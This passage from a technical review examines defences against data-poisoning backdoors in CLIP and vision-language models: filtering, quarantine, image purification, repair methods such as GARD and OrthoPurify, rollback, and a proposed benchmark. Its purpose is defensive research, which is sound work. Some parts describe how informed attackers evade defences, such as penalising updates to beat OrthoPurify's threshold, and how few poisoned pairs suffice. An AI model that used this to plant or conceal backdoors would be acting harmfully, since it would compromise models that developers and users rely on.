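|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Lost | Mostly stays | Lost, often with nothing similar left |
| Rewrite the answer | Keeps its image but gets a model's answer | Weakens if the new answer is right | Probably gets a more common answer |
| Rewrite the image | Loses some detail | Mostly stays | May lose what made it unusual |
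| Down-weight | Has less influence | Stays and may grow | Has less influence |
| Quarantine | Delayed | Mostly stays | Can return after review |

Rewriting the answer is the only option that acts directly on a backdoor the model has already learned, because only rewriting shows the model a trigger with a correct answer. Most of the backdoors tested in DiSP still worked after every poisoned sample was removed. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found much the same with CLIP in *GARD*. After ordinary contrastive training on 20,000 clean images, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 99.9% for BadCLIP and 73.9% for BadVision, which hides a faint pattern across the whole image.

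Down-weighting flagged data is probably not a safe compromise. If 1,500 poisoned pairs each have a weight of 0.05, their combined influence on the model is about the same as that of 75 pairs at full weight, and 75 were enough to backdoor CLIP in Bansal and colleagues' tests. The rest of the data doesn't contradict the trigger, so a low weight mainly slows the learning of the backdoor. None of the papers on multimodal defences discussed here tests down-weighting on its own.

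SafeCLIP quarantines risky pairs, and its defense seems to depend on keeping them out of the image-caption loss. When Bansal and colleagues added separate image and text training but left the false pairs in that loss, three of four attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

Quarantine also lets a person review the flagged pairs. Suppose 0.1% of 600,000 pairs are poisoned, and a filter has 98% recall and a 5% false removal rate. It flags about 30,600 pairs, of which 588 are poisoned. A reviewer who looks at 200 of them at random will see about four poisoned pairs on average, and has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer can recognize a
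dog captioned "banana" as suspicious, but a clean-label sample with a faint trigger would look normal.

At about 100 kilobytes an image, storing all the flagged pairs takes only 3 gigabytes, so a developer has little reason to delete them permanently. Deciding when to return them to training is harder. SafeCLIP's safe set keeps growing, so it would eventually readmit poisoned pairs. A safer rule would readmit a pair only after new evidence, such as a reviewer's approval or many similar pairs from unrelated sources.

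### Rewriting the image

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) removes the trigger from the image and leaves everything else alone. An image-tagging model first extracts tags and more detailed visual features. The method then blurs the image, or transforms it in a similar way, to break up any trigger. Finally, a text-to-image diffusion model restores the detail, guided by the blurred image, the tags and the features.

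In tests on CLIP with a nearly invisible trigger, the ASR fell from 98.3% to 0.2% on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, and from 99.3% to 3.2% on a set of pet photographs. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 and 2.6 points, respectively. The method may also work on training data, but this is an inference, because the tests cleaned images sent to a model that already had a backdoor.

During training, erasing the trigger would be most useful against clean-label attacks, which rewriting the answer can't stop. A patched image of a banana with the answer "A banana." is harmless once the patch is gone. A patched image of a dog with the same answer would become an ordinary mislabelled example, and a few hundred of those hardly matter among millions of pairs. However, incomplete erasure is riskier in training than in use, because the model is trained on the restored image repeatedly and could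 learn whatever trace of the trigger remains.

Restoration also damages clean images, particularly when small details matter. Average clean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 90.8% on traffic signs and from 86.2% to 83.7% on Imagenette, which has ten easily recognised classes. The tagging model uses the 10,000 most frequent tags, so a rare object may have no tag to guide its restoration.

### When a model writes its own training answers

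Rewriting answers requires a generator, and it is risky to use the model being trained. If it has started to learn the backdoor, it may reproduce the attacker's answer for a triggered image. Training on that answer then strengthens the backdoor and makes the next round of rewritten answers worse.

A simple calculation shows how this could build up. Let $q_t$ be the share of triggered images to which the model gives the attacker's answer after update $t$, and let $r$ be the filter's recall. Suppose every update contains new triggered images, the current model rewrites the flagged ones, and the next model reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on. Then

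$$q_{t+1}=(1-r)+r\,q_t$$

Starting from $q_0=0$, this gives $q_t=1-r^t$. With 90% recall, the share is 10% after one update, 41% after five and 65% after ten. If a fixed, clean generator writes the answers, the share stays at 10%.

Real models don't copy proportions so exactly. If most of the triggered images have correct answers, a model that always picks its most likely answer may keep giving the right one, in which case the cycle never starts. But if the attacker's answer is already the most likely, the model will keep writing it, which is probably why DiSP failed when Wan and colleagues left out its targeted masking.

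Freezing the generator therefore helps only if the developer freezes it while it is clean. A trusted pretrained model meets this condition, but it will also write poor answers for a specialised subject it has never learned. An averaged generator is a compromise. If $\theta$ is the current model's weights and $\phi$ the generator's, each training step applies

$$\phi\leftarrow m\phi+(1-m)\theta$$

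With $m=0.999$, the generator lags the model by roughly 1,000 steps. This gives the developer time to notice a problem, but a backdoor that persists in the model will eventually reach the generator too. The closest evidence is from test-time adaptation, where averaging the weights weakened Nguyen and Nguyen's attack but was less effective after they adjusted the attack.

Another control is to accept a new answer only if a second model agrees with it. This worked in PRISM's tests, where CLIP checked the backdoored specialist model, though only for classification. The similarity check in Lin and colleagues' continual defence has a similar purpose, but its benefit is unclear.

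*BYORn* shows that replacing answers during a single fine-tuning run can work. No result discussed here compares frozen, averaged and current generators over a series of updates, where the feedback would show.

### One pass, every epoch or a cache

Yu and colleagues timed several image-cleaning methods on an Nvidia A100 GPU, using 50 images of 256 by 256 pixels. SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per image, and DataElixir, an earlier diffusion-based method, took 15.3 seconds. The table gives the GPU-hours each method would need for 600,000 images at these speeds.

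| Plan | SemPurify | DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| One pass before training | 85 | 2,550 |
| A new pass in each of ten epochs | 850 | 25,500 |
| One pass, stored and reused for ten epochs | 85 | 2,550 |
| One pass over a flagged 5% | 4 | 127 |

Processing images in large batches might reduce these times. The last row leaves out the time needed to flag images. TraceGuard would add three to four hours, judging by its largest test, which used different hardware. Filtering first and cleaning only the flagged images would therefore take roughly eight hours with SemPurify instead of 85, but any poisoned images the filter missed would keep their triggers.

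Cleaning the same image again every epoch makes sense only if the result should change. SemPurify doesn't depend on the model in training, so a developer can store its output. Storing 600,000 uncompressed images of this size takes about 118 gigabytes. A developer can also store scores from a frozen encoder, except those that depend on an example's neighbours. Answers from a model still in training go out of date, so storing an early one could preserve a mistake that the later model would not make.

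The savings are similar in continual adaptation. Suppose a developer makes twelve monthly updates, each with 50,000 new images and 100,000 replayed ones that have already been cleaned. Cleaning every image each month takes 1.8 million image passes in total, or 255 GPU-hours with SemPurify. Reusing the stored versions of the old images reduces this to 85 GPU-hours.

Memory may be a tighter limit than time. SemPurify needed 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which would be unavailable to the training run if both shared a card. Cleaning the data on separate machines before training avoids this but delays the use of each new delivery.

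### Repairing CLIP with images that imitate a trigger

Some poison will get through any of these filters, so a developer also needs a way to repair the model. For CLIP, the starting point is CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023. It continues training on clean image-caption pairs with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

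The repair combines two losses. The first is the usual contrastive loss. The second makes the model represent each image more like an altered copy of itself, and each caption more like a reworded copy, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target caption. With 100,000 clean pairs, using both losses reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a patch attack from 99.9% to 10.5%, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. The contrastive loss alone left the ASR at 99.8%. The second loss alone reduced it to 0.9% but lowered accuracy to 13.1%, so the repair needs both.

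CleanCLIP's weakness is that ordinary alterations rarely resemble the trigger. GARD, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for alterations that disturb the encoder as much as possible. For every clean image $x$ in a batch, it does the following:

1. It records the encoder's vector for the image, $\bar z=f(x)$, as a fixed anchor.
2. It searches for a faint change $\delta$ to the whole image, at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, that moves the vector as far as possible from the anchor:

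$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[1-\mathrm{sim}\left(f(x+\delta),\bar z\right)\right]$$

3. It searches in the same way for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels at the centre of the image.
4. It updates the encoder to bring both altered images, $x^g$ and $x^p$, back to the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\left[1-\mathrm{sim}(f(x^g),\bar z)\right]+0.8\left[1-\mathrm{sim}(f(x^p),\bar z)\right]$$

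The search tends to find the backdoor without using the trigger or the attacker's target. In a model with BadCLIP's backdoor, the patch raised the probability of the attacker's class more than that of any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The patch was twice as wide as the real trigger and in a different place. GARD then trains the encoder to ignore such changes, which corrects it in a way that clean images alone can't.

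GARD reduced the ASR to below 1% for all six attacks on both image encoders tested. Clean accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +0.4 points with a vision transformer and fell by up to 6.2 points with a ResNet-50. These figures may understate the loss of clean performance, because the repair used labelled ImageNet images and accuracy was also tested on ImageNet. When Wang and colleagues repaired models with web captions and tested image-text retrieval, the clean score fell from 81.1% to 73.5% in the worst case.

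Two kinds of adaptive attack also failed. One simulated GARD's updates while planting the backdoor and trained the backdoor to survive them. The other trained the model to react less to GARD's altered images. Both attacks had a success rate of at least 97% before the repair and below 1% after it.

The main difficulty is the clean data. With 20,000 images, the ASR for BadVision was 0.6%, but it was 15.9% with 10,000 and 87.6% with 1,000. The images also have to be almost perfectly clean. Wang and colleagues added a few images with BadCLIP's trigger and the attacker's label to the set of 20,000:

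| Poisoned images added | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 60.6% |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, so a developer can't safely draw the repair set from the stream that the filter has just cleaned. If 0.1% of the stream is poisoned and the filter has 98% recall, a set of 20,000 images contains about 0.4 poisoned images on average and has a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. The repair set has to come from a separate, checked source and stay out of the ordinary data pipeline.

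### Removing the backdoor from the weight update

Repairing vision-language models can require much less clean data, because developers often train only the small adapter. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (October 2026) presents OrthoPurify, a repair method that compares what the adapter learned from the suspect data with what it would have learned from clean data.

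For each weight matrix, let $W_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained weights and $W_{\text{bd}}$ the suspect ones. The suspect update is $\Delta W_{\text{bd}}=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}$. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean samples to get a reference update. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, gives the ten strongest input directions of each update, $V_{\text{bd}}$ and $V_{\text{pb}}$. The angles between the two sets come from a second decomposition:

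$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

A small angle means that clean training also uses the direction. OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked by the backdoor, collects these directions in a matrix $D$, and subtracts their part of the update:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W_{\text{bd}}DD^\top$$

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs, the suspect update uses the first and third, and the clean update uses the first and second. The angles are 0° and 90°, and $D$ contains the third input direction. If

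$$\Delta W_{\text{bd}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{then the repaired update is}\quad\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks, the repair stopped every attack. The clean score usually changed little or rose, but in the worst case it fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card. GARD took 42.5 minutes and CleanCLIP more than three and a half hours, but both repair a different type of model.

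An informed attacker can defeat the default 50° threshold by penalising, during training, any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions, which shrinks the angles. Over a range of penalty strengths, the ASR after repair was 91% to 96% at 50°. Lowering the threshold to 20° reduced the ASR to 0%, and a stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor without any repair. The clean captioning score at 20° was up to 8.5 points lower than without a repair. A defender who expects informed attackers should probably start at the lower threshold and check the clean score, because the model's ordinary behaviour would not show that 50° had failed.

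Another test measured whether the backdoor comes back when the repaired models are trained on 10 to 500 new poisoned samples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50. After OrthoPurify, the ASR rose much more slowly. This is encouraging, but the test didn't include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it can't show whether OrthoPurify left some trace of the backdoor.

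Both this repair and a related one need the original weights, so neither can run if a developer has kept only the latest ones. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the adapter channels that react most to small disturbances and resets them to their pretrained values, which brings the ASR to near zero.

These repairs are quick enough that a developer could run one after every update, whether or not anything looks wrong. On clean models, OrthoPurify raised three of four scores but lowered the fourth from 71.0 to 66.9, and nobody has measured what happens when such changes accumulate. If a model has learned several tasks in sequence and the 64 clean samples cover only the latest one, directions that belong to older tasks could look hijacked. On a model that had learned only one task, clean samples from a different dataset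 or task still gave an ASR of 0%, but captioning scores were up to 9.7 points lower than before the repair.

### What a rollback needs

If a repair fails, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the poison arrived and train again on cleaner data. This requires records that many training pipelines may not keep:

- The pretrained weights and a checkpoint from before every update, with the optimiser's state if training is to resume exactly.
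- The examples used in each update, stored as data and not just as web links.
- Each example's source, arrival date, score and threshold, and the version of the encoder that scored it.
- The original answer or image wherever the defence rewrote one, and the version of the generator that did it.
- The contents of the replay buffer at each update, since poison there can re-enter a restored model.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so twelve monthly checkpoints need roughly 170 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's state. If only a small adapter changes, the saved copies are hundreds of times smaller.

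A developer who knows the trigger can easily find the right checkpoint by measuring the ASR of every saved model. Without the trigger, the developer has to use the training records to narrow the search. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, for example, the source field shows which updates used its data. The developer also has to keep checkpoints for longer than a backdoor is likely to stay hidden, since three months of checkpoints aren't enough to roll back an attack that took six months to discover.

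### A test for defences that run during training

No test of the defences discussed here has covered the whole integration problem. A suitable test could split 600,000 image-text pairs into twelve updates of 50,000 and run the same defence, with the same settings, on five versions of this stream.

| Stream | Poisoned pairs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | The defence removes useful data or wears the model down |
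| Early burst | 480 in the second update | Replay or frozen modules preserve the backdoor |
| Late burst | 480 in the eleventh update | The reference model or threshold is out of date |
| Slow | 40 in every update | No single update contains enough poison to notice |
| Informed attacker | 480, divided as the attacker likes | The poison arrives when the defence is weakest |

The informed attacker should know when the defence rescores old data, resets thresholds, replaces its generator and readmits quarantined examples. Each poisoned stream should have one version with false captions and another with correct captions, since several of the filters depend on a mismatch between image and caption.

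The researchers should measure the ASR after every update and report both the highest and final values. An average can hide a serious failure, because an ASR of 60% after one update and 0% after the other eleven averages 5%. The number of test images also matters. If the attack fails on 200 out of 200 triggered images, the true ASR could still be about 1.5%.

The defended model's clean performance should be compared with that of an undefended model trained on the clean stream. A loss of half a point per update is hard to see at first but could add up to six points by the end. Rare categories should be scored separately, because a defence could delete most of their examples without much effect on the average.

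The comparison should also give every defence the same total compute, including scoring, rewriting, repairs and retraining. The baseline would be a simple offline pass that scores all the data received so far with a frozen encoder, deletes what it flags and retrains from the last trusted checkpoint. If an integrated defence uses 850 GPU-hours to clean images every epoch, the baseline should be allowed the same amount for retraining.
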